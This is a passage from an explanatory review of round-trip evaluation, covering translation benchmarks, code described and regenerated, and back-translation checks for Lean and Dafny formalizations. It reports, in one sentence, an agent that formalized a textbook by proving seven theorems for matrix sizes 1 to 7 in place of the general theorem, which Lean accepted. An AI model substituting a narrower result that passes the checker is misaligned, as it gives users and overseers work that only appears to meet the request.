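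*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests one language at a time, which makes the scores easier to interpret. In it, 53 models, in 82 configurations, translated 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back. The same model did both steps, in separate requests. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then judged how much of the meaning had survived, on a scale from 1 to 5. For nearly every sentence, the judges also received a note of what had to survive, such as the hint of dishonesty in "I'm not saying he lied, but…". The benchmark leaves out puns and deliberate ambiguity because they may not survive even a good translation.

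On the 50 hardest sentences, with ratings rescaled to a 0–1 range, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort scored highest, at 0.82. Averaged over all models, Portuguese scored 0.89 and Fijian 0.29. Scores rose closely with the amount of web text in each language, as one would expect if they reflect ability. The test also caught real losses of meaning. Passages about two people of the same gender most reliably caused errors in strong models, whose translations kept the events but lost who did what. "She dismissed his concerns" might come back as "the concerns were dismissed".

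The two benchmarks' results on extended reasoning differ mostly for informal language and a few models. Burkert and colleagues found that reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons, whereas Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that it often hurts. But in LiT's overall results, five of the seven models tested with and without reasoning did better with it, by 5 to 17 percentage points, and the other two did only about a point worse.

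M-GATE also has the more careful human check, in which three professional linguists rated 300 of the round trips, covering 12 languages. Their average rating correlated at 0.78 with the judges' average, and the figure was about the same for low-resource languages as for German or Japanese. Individual linguists agreed with each other slightly less, at about 0.71, so it would be hard to expect closer agreement from the judges.

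However, the linguists, like the judges, saw only the two English texts and the notes on meaning, not the Fijian translation in between. Their ratings therefore show that the judges are good at comparing English sentences, but not whether a high score means good Fijian.

The biggest limitation Burkert and colleagues acknowledge is that one score covers both directions, so a low score for Fijian doesn't show which step went wrong, and errors may cancel out. They have stored the intermediate translations but haven't analyzed them yet.

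They also deliberately ignore style. When they looked for harder test sentences, they found that idioms survived the round trip almost perfectly. The models may have chosen good equivalents or translated the idioms word for word, and it's impossible to tell which from the English alone.

Round-trip translation can also miss grammatical errors, since a wrong ending on a Finnish noun may disappear when the text is translated back into English. M-GATE tests grammar separately, by asking models to spot errors in sentences that linguists wrote to fool them. Across configurations, the correlation between grammar and translation scores was only 0.56, and the GPT-5 models were among the best translators but weak on grammar. This suggests that a good round-trip score is a poor substitute for a grammar check, although a model that fails to spot subtle errors may not make them in its own translations.

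### Checking a single sentence

The round trip is a much weaker guide to the quality of a single translated sentence than to average quality over hundreds. The largest test is again in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, which uses human ratings of about 83,000 passages translated from Chinese to English and 65,000 from English to German, most of them a sentence long. The table gives each method's correlation with those ratings. COMET-QE is a model trained on human ratings to score a translation directly against the original, without a reference translation.

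| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip, BLEU | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Round trip, several measures combined | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| COMET-QE | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| COMET-QE plus round trip | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Even the combined round-trip measures account for only about 5% of the variation in the Chinese-to-English ratings and 20% in the English-to-German ones. Human ratings are noisy, which limits how well any method can predict them, but COMET-QE did much better on the same ratings. Adding the round trip to it helped only slightly. For these two well-resourced pairs, evaluating the translation directly is clearly better. A round trip makes more sense for languages that have no model like COMET-QE, but those are the languages where translating back is least reliable.

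Some of the noise comes from differences between languages rather than translation errors. *SemMT* (2020), which describes a method for finding bugs in translation software, notes that nouns in Chinese and Japanese have the same form in the singular and the plural. So a correct Chinese translation of "Send the files" can come back as "Send the file".

Weak evidence about single sentences can still add up to strong evidence about a system. Suppose the better of two systems gets the higher round-trip score on only 55% of sentences. A single sentence is almost no help in identifying the better system, but over 1,000 sentences, if the results are independent, the better system will score higher on a majority of them about 99.9% of the time.

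Like repeated checks of a single output, though, a longer test only gets rid of random errors. If the worse system tends to score higher because it copies words or translates idioms literally, a longer test makes it more likely that the worse system will come out ahead.

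## Do round trips through code measure programming ability?

Round-trip translation scores depend heavily on the method of comparing two sentences. Code is easier to compare, because anyone can run two programs on the same inputs and see whether they do the same thing, even if they look different. Many software projects already include unit tests for this purpose.

### Describing code and writing it again

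Allamanis and colleagues built their round trip on these tests. They take a short piece of code from a file and ask a model to describe it in at most 128 characters. Then they replace the code with the description, written as a "TODO" comment, and ask the same model to fill the gap. The trip scores 1 if the new code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The character limit keeps wordy models from gaining an advantage. It also makes copying the code into the description harder, though the shortest pieces in their data would fit.

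One of their examples is a function that goes through a list and skips any item it has seen recently. It keeps a "window" of the latest items and a count of each. The deleted lines handle a full window by looking up the oldest item and lowering its count. Google's Gemini Pro described these lines three times. Its first description explained the counting but left out the condition that the window must be full, and the code written from it failed. The second included the condition, and the code passed. The third referred to the newest item instead of the oldest, and the code failed, so the score was 1/3.

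The code that passed removed the oldest item from the window, whereas the original only read it. This made no difference, because a full window drops its oldest item anyway when a new one arrives. Comparing the text of the two programs would have penalized a correct answer.

A model's result on a benchmark is its average score over all the pieces of code, and its forward lift is that result minus its score when the comment is only "TODO: Implement." The researchers set randomness fairly high for the descriptions, so that the three would differ, and low for the code.

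To check whether these scores measure programming ability, they used two existing benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, each with a written description, a correct solution and tests. ARCADE has data-analysis questions, such as which country received the most aid, with the code that answers them. The ordinary score is the percentage of problems that a model solves on its first try from the human description. In the round trip, the model writes its own description from the correct solution, without seeing the human one.

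| Model | HumanEval, ordinary | HumanEval, round trip | HumanEval, forward lift | ARCADE, ordinary | ARCADE, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | −0.2 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6 | 18.3 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 6.5 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 3.7 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 25.4 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 11.1 |
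| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 30.4 | 24.8 | 15.1 |

DeepSeekCoder solved 75.6% of the HumanEval problems in the ordinary way and 40.2% by round trip. Its lift was 30.4 points, so it must have scored 9.8% with the uninformative comment. It could solve those problems because the function's name stays in the file, and a name like "is_palindrome" reveals the task. The 30.4 points that came from its descriptions make up about three quarters of its round-trip score. The round-trip score is lower than the ordinary one for at least two reasons. HumanEval's own descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which nobody asked the model to supply, and some of the model's descriptions were presumably bad.

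The lift also separates models with similar raw scores. PaLM 2-S* and Gemini Nano 2 have nearly the same round-trip score. Without any description, though, PaLM 2-S* would have scored only 8.5% and Nano 2 would have scored 15.2%, so most of Nano 2's score came from guesses based on the surrounding code.

### How much does a correlation of 0.96 show?

Across the seven models, the correlation between ordinary and round-trip scores is 0.96 on both benchmarks. The two scores rank the models differently in one of the 21 pairs on HumanEval and in two on ARCADE. The HumanEval pair is PaLM 2-S* and Nano 2, whose round-trip scores differ by 0.6 points. That is within the noise, since ten repeats of the experiment had a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

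Luck can't explain such close agreement, but general ability explains a lot of it. The models range from poor to good, and almost any sensible programming test would put them in roughly the same order. The ordinary HumanEval and ARCADE scores in the table have a correlation of 0.82, even though they come from quite different problems. So the round trip does better than an unrelated programming test would, though not by as much as 0.96 suggests. Allamanis and colleagues note that the three PaLM models are the same size, so size can't explain their order. But three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

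The score also combines the ability to write code with the ability to describe it. A model that writes excellent code but describes code badly will score poorly, and the score doesn't show why. This matters to someone who needs a model only to write code.

Finally, the round trip starts from code that is already correct, and writing code, the ability being measured, is the last step. This is like testing an English-to-German translation system by starting with German text, which was also the better way to rank translation systems. It's a sensible design for a benchmark, but it can't check a program that a model has just written for a user, because there is no correct code to start from.

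### Real projects and real edits

This benchmark needs only code with tests, so researchers can use it where nobody has written programming problems. Allamanis and colleagues collected 77 open-source Python projects and sampled pieces of 32 to 384 characters. They threw out any piece whose deletion didn't change the test results, about 40% of the sample, because the tests couldn't show whether a rewrite of it was good. They kept the 58 projects that still had at least 80 pieces each, which left 5,961 pieces in total.

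Scores for Gemini Pro and Gemini Nano 2 varied widely from project to project. Both did very well on TheAlgorithms, a collection of textbook algorithms for teaching, and worst on jedi, a tool that analyses Python code. The researchers conclude that HumanEval and ARCADE miss much of the variety in real programming. That is plausible, but the scores may also vary because some projects have laxer tests than others and because textbook algorithms probably appear many times in training data. Without ordinary scores for these projects, it's hard to tell how much of the variation reflects programming ability.

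They also tried a round trip on 1,000 edits that programmers had made after a colleague's review. The model received the old and new code and described the change. It then had to reproduce the new code exactly from the old code and its own description. (Unlike an undo check, this repeats the edit instead of reversing it.) Gemini Pro succeeded 12.9% of the time and Nano 2 5.2%. When the description was only "Edit.", both succeeded at most 0.5% of the time.

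Exact match is a harsh standard, but BLEU, a softer one, was useless here. The two models had BLEU scores of 73.7 and 72.3 because most of the code stays the same in any edit, so a model can score well by changing nothing.

When the models worked from the reviewers' actual comments instead, Gemini Pro again did better, scoring 19.4% against 11.7%. But the comments are an unreliable reference. In one case the reviewer asked the programmer to check whether a program had finished, but the recorded edit replaced "localhost" with "127.0.0.1". A model that followed the comment got no credit, whereas all three of Gemini Pro's descriptions led back to the recorded edit. For data like these, a round trip may well be fairer than the ordinary test.

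### Five trips in a row

*Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) starts its round trips with a request in words, as users do. In its method, IdentityChain, a model writes a program from a human-written description, describes its own program, writes a new program from that description, and continues for five trips. After each trip, the researchers run the old and new programs on the same test inputs and compare the exact outputs, including any error messages. Checking only whether both programs pass or both fail would miss cases where two broken programs fail the same test in different ways.

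They also replace the function's name with "func" after the first program, so that the model can't use the name as a hint. This removes one such hint, whereas Allamanis and colleagues subtract the effect of hints like it.

The later programs are never compared with the human's description, so an incorrect program counts as consistent if the later ones behave the same way. A model that answered every request with the same program could be perfectly consistent. Min and colleagues therefore also report how often the first program was correct and its behaviour stayed the same for five round trips.

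On HumanEvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with more tests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 started out close, with 71.8% and 74.8% of their initial programs correct. Only 40.5% of GPT-3.5's programs were both correct and unchanged after five round trips, compared with 63.8% of GPT-4's. Most of the losses came in the first three trips. GPT-4-Turbo started higher than either, at 81.0%, but ended at 59.5%, below GPT-4.

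Min and colleagues conclude that consistency is a different quality from accuracy, while Allamanis and colleagues, who discuss IdentityChain, emphasize how closely their own score tracks accuracy. Their results are more alike than these conclusions suggest. Across the 13 models in the final version of *Beyond Accuracy*, the correlation between initial accuracy and consistency after one trip is 0.94 on HumanEvalPlus and 0.95 on MBPP. When the two measures rank a pair of models in opposite orders, the models tend to be similar in ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, and these are the models a buyer would most want to tell apart.

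The evidence about individual programs is much weaker. People judged whether each description GPT-3.5 wrote in one trip on 163 problems matched the program it described. *Beyond Accuracy* reports a correlation of only 0.46 between their judgments and the match in test outputs. Part of the shortfall comes from strict grading. The judges rejected any description that contained a wrong example, even if the rest was right, but a model could ignore the example and still write the correct program. Wrong examples were a common mistake. Models also tended to overlook data types, and to describe what a program does when a condition holds but not when it doesn't.

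Still, running the programs was clearly better than comparing their text. CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code, correlated at just 0.18 with the human verdicts. This is a problem for using the method on code without tests. *SONAR* (2026), which scores summaries of code by having a model rebuild the code from them, falls back on measures of code similarity because few available datasets include tests.

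### Compressing and decompressing by hand

A description can leave out details that the tests don't check. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving ordinary language out of the round trip. Its benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, gives a model a string and the code of a program that compresses or decompresses text. The model has to compress or decompress the string without running the program. In half of the tasks, it gets the opposite program from the one it needs, such as the decompressor when it has to compress.

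The benchmark uses 250 strings, including log entries, configuration files and small tables, and four standard compression algorithms. The simplest is run-length encoding, which turns "110" into two 1s and one 0. The researchers tested 15 open models with up to 33 billion parameters. The best was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The table gives the percentage of strings that QwQ-32B got right in at least one of five attempts.

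| Algorithm | Compress, given compressor | Compress, given decompressor | Decompress, given decompressor | Decompress, given compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| LZW | 18.0 | 18.7 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| Arithmetic | 27.6 | 41.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Huffman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 11.1 |

Huffman coding gives common characters shorter codes. To compress a string, the model has to count every character, build a codebook from the counts and write out the result. None of the 15 models managed this when given the compressor's code. Decompressing is easier because the codebook comes with the compressed string.

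Maveli and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence that models lack a coherent understanding of code that works in both directions. The table doesn't fit this interpretation very well, because apart from the zeros, QwQ always did better when given the opposite program, although working backwards is supposed to be harder. The researchers suggest that inverting a decompressor is simpler than simulating a compressor, but that wouldn't explain why having the compressor helped with decompression. These are textbook algorithms, so perhaps the model recognized them and worked from memory.

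The steep drop for arithmetic coding, from 27.6% to 2.3%, may partly come from the scoring. This algorithm turns a string into one number between 0 and 1, along with a table of character counts. The benchmark accepts a number within 0.001 of the correct one, but recovering all but very short strings takes far more decimal places. A model can therefore get credit for compressed output that can't be decompressed into the original string.

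The main results also give a separate score for each direction, so they don't show what share of strings would come back unchanged from a complete round trip. For arithmetic coding, that share can hardly be more than the 2% or 3% that QwQ could decompress.

Asking the models to criticize and revise their answers helped in the first round and very little in the second, even though the procedure stopped as soon as an answer was correct, which a real user couldn't arrange. Training QwQ on worked examples helped more. When the trained model was given the compressor for compressing and the decompressor for decompressing, it got 80% right on run-length compression and 79% on arithmetic compression, but only 31% on arithmetic decompression and still 0% on Huffman compression. These test sets were probably small, since percentages such as 30.77 and 78.57 match 4 out of 13 and 11 out of 14.

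These round trips measure how carefully a model can follow a long procedure without running the code. That skill is useful for finding bugs, but a programmer who wanted to compress a file would just run the program. The benchmark also leaves out the strongest models of 2026, so its scores of zero don't show what those models can do.

### Does a change survive the trip?

Programmers often need a change in one file to carry over correctly into another. *Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs* (Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti, 2026) tests LLMs on this using data models and database schemas. A data model is a diagram of the kinds of things a program deals with, called classes, and their attributes. The schema defines the matching tables and columns in the database, so if someone renames a class in the data model, the schema has to change too.

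The researchers took ten matching pairs, each a schema and its data model, and made ten kinds of edit to each pair by hand. A language model received the edited schema and wrote the corresponding data model. In a second request, it turned its own data model back into a schema. Because the researchers had edited both files, they had a correct version of each and could check the intermediate data model as well as the final schema. This makes the study more informative than an ordinary round trip, but it also means the method isn't reference-free.

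Each model made 100 round trips. The table shows how many files opened in standard software, and how many contained the edit, applied consistently.

| Model | Data model opens | Edit in data model | Final schema opens | Edit in final schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 95 | 88 | 77 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 74 | 65 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88 | 75 | 55 | 70 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 71 | 55 | 70 | 46 |

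Checking that the file opens is a poor test of whether the edit survived. Qwen's final schemas opened more often than DeepSeek's but contained the edit much less often.

Dao and colleagues conclude that models handle small edits reliably and struggle with larger reorganizations, but their counts only partly support this. Across the four models, deleting an attribute survived the full trip in 37 of 40 cases and splitting a class in two survived in 33, but renaming an attribute survived in only 20. The models did struggle with the details of splits. On average, only 50% to 68% of the lines were correct after the first step, depending on the model. Each model had only ten cases per edit, and people judged the results by hand, so small differences don't mean much.

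The most useful results for judging round trips concern errors made in the first step. Sometimes the second step preserved them. In one case, an edit limited each "pair" in a data structure to a single value. GPT-5's data model allowed many values again, and so did its final schema. Each file looked reasonable by itself, but comparing the final schema with the starting one would reveal the error.

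In other cases the second step repaired the mistake, which Dao and colleagues call "self-healing". This may be why some scores rose during the trip. When Gemini 2.5 had to carry over the new name of a class, an average of 88% of the lines in its data models were correct, compared with 99.96% in the schemas it made from them. For split classes, DeepSeek's average rose from 66% to 88%. Some of the faulty lines in the data models may have been harmless or had no counterpart in a schema. But a user who compared only Gemini's two schemas would have found almost nothing wrong, and might well have trusted a data model that still had mistakes.

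## Can a program or formal statement be checked by translating it back into words?

Suppose someone with a spreadsheet of Super Bowl results asks an assistant how many times New Orleans has won. The assistant writes a short Python program and reports the number it produces. The program runs without errors, so a user who can't read Python may never find out that it counted games played in New Orleans instead of games New Orleans won.

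*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) presents a spreadsheet add-in that translates the code back into English. For this request, the add-in showed the step "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans". One participant saw the mistake immediately and told the system to look at the Winner column instead.

A *grounded utterance* must describe what the code does and also work as a command that produces the same code when given back to the system. The user sees it as a list of steps and can edit any of them. In one example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks for the average mission length. The code divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS", the label for Space Shuttle flights, appears in the list of missions, so it ignores flights on other spacecraft. The description mentions counting "STS", so the journalist can change that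 step to count the commas between missions and add one.

Codex, an early OpenAI model, wrote the code, but an ordinary program wrote the descriptions by filling in a template for each operation. This program doesn't use the user's request, so it can't correct the code's mistakes in its descriptions. However, someone has to write the templates, and the ones used here covered only common operations.

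To test whether the descriptions worked as commands, Liu and colleagues generated code from a request, described the code, and generated new code from the description. Codex sometimes added harmless lines, such as one that prints the table, so requiring identical programs was too strict, and they also compared the outputs. These matched about 85% of the time on 126 requests based on forum questions and 191 from the study. The descriptions were therefore fairly stable, but, as with IdentityChain, a program can pass this test and still be wrong.

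In the study, 12 people used this system and 12 used a version that gave general advice, such as breaking the task into steps. Everyone finished all three tasks. The people with grounded utterances took a little longer and needed slightly more attempts, though neither difference was statistically significant, and the two groups rated their systems about equally easy to use. But after a wrong answer, the people with grounded utterances were better at recognizing a partly correct result, and they moved on to the next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. They also said the utterances made them trust the results more, but the study didn't test whether that trust was justified.

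### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Mathematicians have a similar problem with proof assistants such as Lean, which check proofs written in a formal language. *Autoformalization* means using a model to translate ordinary mathematics into such a language. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, but it doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches the original. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), Meek, Ge and colleagues had an agent formalize a textbook that includes a theorem about matrices of any size. The agent instead proved seven theorems, covering only sizes 1 to 7, and Lean accepted them all.

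A translation into formal language often compiles without matching the original statement. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that 87.2% of one agent's translations of 227 university-level statements compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as valid code. Judge models accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers checked the rejected translations and confirmed real errors in most of them, accounting for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures.

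Formally verified software can also fail to do what was asked. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list. If the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof assistant will confirm this.

One way to check a formal statement is to have one model describe it in English without seeing the request, and have another compare that description with the request. In one test, the request was to remove the front element of a list, but the formal statement had a wrong index. The description mentioned "all elements except the last one", and the second model reported the mismatch.

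### The missing word "nonempty"

The back-translation can also hide an error. Take the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive.) The word "nonempty" matters because an empty set has no point where the function could reach a maximum. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, show a Lean version that leaves this condition out. In words, it claims:

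For every compact set K and every function f that is continuous on K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

The formal statement that every continuous function on a compact set K attains its maximum is false when K is empty. A literal back-translation would leave out "nonempty", and a careful comparison with the original would reveal the omission. But the model doing the back-translation has probably seen this theorem many times. If it writes "nonempty compact set" because that is what the theorem ought to say, the two English sentences match and the false statement passes. Brislin had the same worry about human translators who make sense of a bad translation.

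Mathematicians take "nonempty" for granted, so a textbook may leave it out, as the English version in Mohammad and Sheikh's example does. Even a literal back-translation then fails, because the faulty Lean statement comes back as a perfect match and the correct one comes back with an extra word, which a strict comparison might treat as an added condition.

Nobody can prove a false theorem, so anyone who tries to prove this one will probably discover the problem. Another of their faulty versions is more dangerous. It requires only that for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x). The same x no longer has to work for every y, so the statement is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean will accept a short proof of it, and a loose English description such as "there is always a point where f is at least as large" fits both this version and the intended one. Unwanted extra conditions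 are dangerous because they also make a theorem easier to prove.

Amster and colleagues measured how much more charitable the back-translating model becomes when it is shown the request. The check then caught between 6.0 and 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty statements, depending on the formal language. Hiding the request is therefore worthwhile, but a model can still recognize a famous theorem and describe the usual version instead of the one it was given.

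### How often do wrong statements pass?

The table compares back-translation with a direct judge, a model that sees both the request and the formal statement. In the tests by Amster and colleagues, both methods used the same list of harmless differences to ignore and errors to look for. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

| Test | Method | Faulty statements accepted | Faithful statements rejected |
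|---|---|---|---|
| Amster and colleagues, Lean | Back-translation | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| | Direct judge | 4.1% | 29.5% |
| Amster and colleagues, Dafny | Back-translation | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| | Direct judge | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| Mohammad and Sheikh, Lean | Back-translation | 41.1% | 3.0% |
| | Direct judge | 36.7% | 3.0% |

Both groups made most of their faulty statements by deliberately damaging correct ones, so they knew the right verdicts without asking experts. Amster and colleagues also included many rewrites that didn't change the meaning, to stop a judge from scoring well just by noticing edits. Mohammad and Sheikh's figures are less reliable, because they report 2,183 statements in their benchmark but the category totals add up to 2,132.

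Amster and colleagues rank the methods by averaging their success rates on faithful and faulty statements, and back-translation scores highest in all four languages they tested. On Lean, it accepted nearly three times as many faulty statements as the direct judge, but it still scored higher because it rejected far fewer faithful ones. Someone mainly worried about building on a wrong theorem might reasonably prefer the judge.

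*Mathesis* (2025) compares the methods with human labels and finds the opposite pattern. On Lean versions of Chinese university entrance exam problems, the back-translation check rejected half of the correct statements, but 93% of those it accepted were correct. The direct judge accepted every correct statement, but only 73% of those it accepted were correct. Back-translation accepted about 4 wrong statements for every 100 correct ones in the sample, and the judge accepted about 37.

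These differences may come more from how strict the comparison is than from the round trip itself. In the original version of Amster and colleagues' tool, the comparing model was instructed to prefer flagging a mismatch, whereas in the version they tested it is only asked whether the two texts give the same guarantee. When Mohammad and Sheikh adjusted both methods to reject the same share of faithful statements, the methods performed about equally well.

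Meek and colleagues ran both checks on three large formalization projects. The overall results were similar. In the textbook project, for example, the direct judge found that 42% of statements differed from the source, and the round trip found 40%. But the two methods gave the same verdict on only 73% to 78% of statements, depending on the project, and they would have agreed on 52% to 70% by chance. Two of the researchers reviewed 20 of the direct judge's verdicts on the textbook and agreed with 18. They didn't do the same for the round trip, so it's unclear which method to believe when the two disagree.

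Stronger models reduce the advantage of back-translation. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single direct comparison with the list did about as well as a version of the round trip in which the judge also saw the formal statement. When translations are better, a rejection is also less likely to indicate a real error. *Beyond Compilation* reports that when an older model, GPT-5.2, judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, newer models reviewed its 54 rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors.

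### Translating twice and proving the versions equal

Comparing English sentences is unreliable, so another option is to translate the back-translation into formal language again and compare the two formal versions. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model turned each rule into a logical formula, translated the formula into English, and wrote a new formula from the English. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then checked whether any situation could make one formula true and the other false.

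Across two models, 57% of the rules passed on the first attempt. One of the researchers judged a sample of 25 formulas without seeing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. But 8 of the 11 that had failed were also faithful, and the other three had only minor errors, so most of the failures were false alarms.

The check misses the same kind of error as IdentityChain because it never compares anything with the original rule. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that if the first formula drops a condition and an accurate back-translation leaves it out too, the check won't catch the error. A charitable back-translation therefore has the opposite effect here, since restoring the missing condition would probably make the two formulas differ and expose the error.

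When a rule failed, a model tried to find and repair the faulty step, which raised the pass rate to 83%. Repeating a check until something passes could easily let in more bad formulas, but there was little sign of that. A small language model compared the original rules with the back-translations and flagged 15% of the passing rules as unrelated or contradictory, both before and after the repairs. Its judgments were noisy, so this is only mild reassurance.

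In mathematics, proving two statements equivalent can be too easy. Lean's library contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational. Logically, each of these facts implies the other, because a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly. Any two provable theorems are equivalent in this sense, so a stronger prover will accept more unrelated pairs. (Traffic laws mostly avoid this problem because logic alone can't prove them.)

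Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, asked a language model to prove that candidate statements were equivalent to trusted references. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model succeeded for about two in five of the pairs that did not mean the same thing. They therefore inspect each proof and accept it only if it gradually turns one statement into the other, using steps such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from the library. This check accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and, with the best prompt, 330 of 407 equivalent ones. Rejecting the other 77 equivalent pairs is a reasonable tradeoff for having no false passes, at least on this test.

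### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these ideas. It takes a program, an English description of it, and formal annotations stating what must be true before and after the program runs. Clover then makes six checks. In the first, the Dafny verifier proves that the program satisfies the annotations. In the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three items from another alone. Clover compares the result with the original by running programs on test inputs, proving annotations equivalent, or asking GPT-4 whether two descriptions match.

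Clover accepts a program only if it passes all six checks. On 60 textbook-level programs, it accepted 45 of the correct versions, or 52 when each check had ten tries. It rejected all 240 incorrect versions in both cases. The incorrect versions all satisfied their annotations, so the verifier alone would have accepted them.

Back-translation by itself did much worse. When GPT-4 wrote a new description from the annotations and compared it with the original, it accepted all 60 correct programs, but also 72 of the 180 incorrect ones in which the description and the annotations disagreed. GPT-4 often failed to notice when one description left something out. Allowing ten tries raised the false passes to 106, because a program needed only one match to be accepted.

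The check in the other direction was far more accurate. GPT-4 wrote new annotations from the English description, and Dafny tried to prove them equivalent to the existing ones. On a single try, this accepted 51 of the 60 correct programs and only 3 of the same 180 incorrect ones. It did better partly because a proof is stricter than GPT-4's judgment. It also starts from the original English, so a condition missing from the existing annotations can reappear in the new ones. In the Texas experiment, the second formula came from the back-translation, which might already have lost such a condition.

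Clover would probably do worse in everyday use than these results suggest. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the test is a poor measure of how well Clover catches mistakes that GPT-4 would make twice, like the wrong exchange rate in the ledger example. Clover did find real mistakes in an existing set of programs that people had translated from Python. Of the 33 programs it could handle, it accepted 24, all correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 were wrong.

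### Who should read the back-translation?

The person who made the request knows what they meant, which is a big advantage over a model that has only the wording to go on. If someone asks for houses built since 1970, only that person knows whether a house built in 1970 counts. They can settle the question when they read the description "year built greater than 1970".

But people can't read everything. The three projects that Meek and colleagues examined contain about 3,400 statements, and a tired reader may overlook a missing "nonempty" as easily as GPT-4 did. Someone who doesn't know Lean also can't tell when a back-translation describes the intended statement rather than the actual one. The spreadsheet users were better off because a program wrote their descriptions from fixed templates and they could also see the results. In the astronaut example, the journalist first becomes suspicious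 on seeing empty cells in the results.

Models can read thousands of statements, but they sometimes misunderstand conventions that an expert would recognize. The textbook in Meek and colleagues' project calls a matrix power-bounded if some constant limits the size of all its powers. The Lean definition has the user supply the constant, a standard way to write such definitions. The direct judge mistook this for an extra condition and rejected the definition, but the two experts accepted it.

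None of these studies had people and models read the same back-translations, so they don't show whether people or models catch more errors. Amster and colleagues found that their judge model scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower with both the formal statement and the English description than with the description alone, mainly because it rejected more statements that were faithful.

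## Can the request be recovered from the answer?

It makes sense to translate a formal theorem back into English because it should have the same content as the sentence it came from. An answer has different content from its question, so a model given only "Paris" can only guess whether the question was "What is the capital of France?"

FLIP, the method from Wang and colleagues, scores the answer by the word overlap (F1) between that guess and the real request.

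Suppose the request is "List three causes of the French Revolution", but the answer is so general that the model guesses "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". The scoring rule ignores capitals, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". That leaves six words in the request and nine in the guess, and they share four: "causes", "of", "French" and "Revolution". So 4/9 of the guess's words occur in the request, and 4/6 of the request's words occur in the guess. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two fractions:

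F1 = 2 × (4/9 × 4/6) / (4/9 + 4/6) = 8/15, or about 0.53

(Ignoring articles also lowers the score of the wrong-date guess in the deadline example, from 0.89 to 0.88.)

### Why the answer drops out of the score

Wang and colleagues derive this score from probability theory. Let x be the real request, y the answer, x′ a guessed request and r the score. Many requests could have led to the same answer, so in principle the score should take all of them into account, each weighted by how probable it is:

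p(r | x, y) = the sum, over every possible x′, of p(r | x, x′) × p(x′ | y)

This formula contains two assumptions. The term p(x′ | y) leaves out the real request, which is valid because the guessing model never sees it. The term p(r | x, x′) leaves out the answer, which means the answer can affect the score only through the guess.

Nobody can sum over every possible request, so we keep only the most probable guess. The score is then the similarity between x and that guess. This approximation is reasonable if one guess is far more probable than the others, or if the other likely guesses would get nearly the same score. FLIP instead uses the single guess the model produces, which may not be the most probable.

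The derivation assumes that an answer matters only through the guess it produces about the request, so a false answer can score as well as a true one. The derivation therefore doesn't show that similarity between the guessed and actual requests measures the quality of the answer.

### Answers to the wrong question

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models, which score answers during training. In most of its tests, the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing gets 25%. FLIP scores the four answers separately and picks the one with the highest score.

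Wang and colleagues used 1,313 requests from the benchmark, divided into four groups according to what is wrong with the bad answers:

- In the "Focus" group, a language model slightly rewrote the request, and the bad answers respond to the rewritten version.
- In the factuality group, the bad answers contain false statements, some of which a model made on instruction.
- In the precise-instructions group, the bad answers break a rule in the request, such as "Answer without the letter u".
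- In the mathematics group, the bad answers have the wrong result.

They tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters and compared FLIP with three ways of using the same models as judges. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, chose from all four answers at once, or compared them in pairs. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices.

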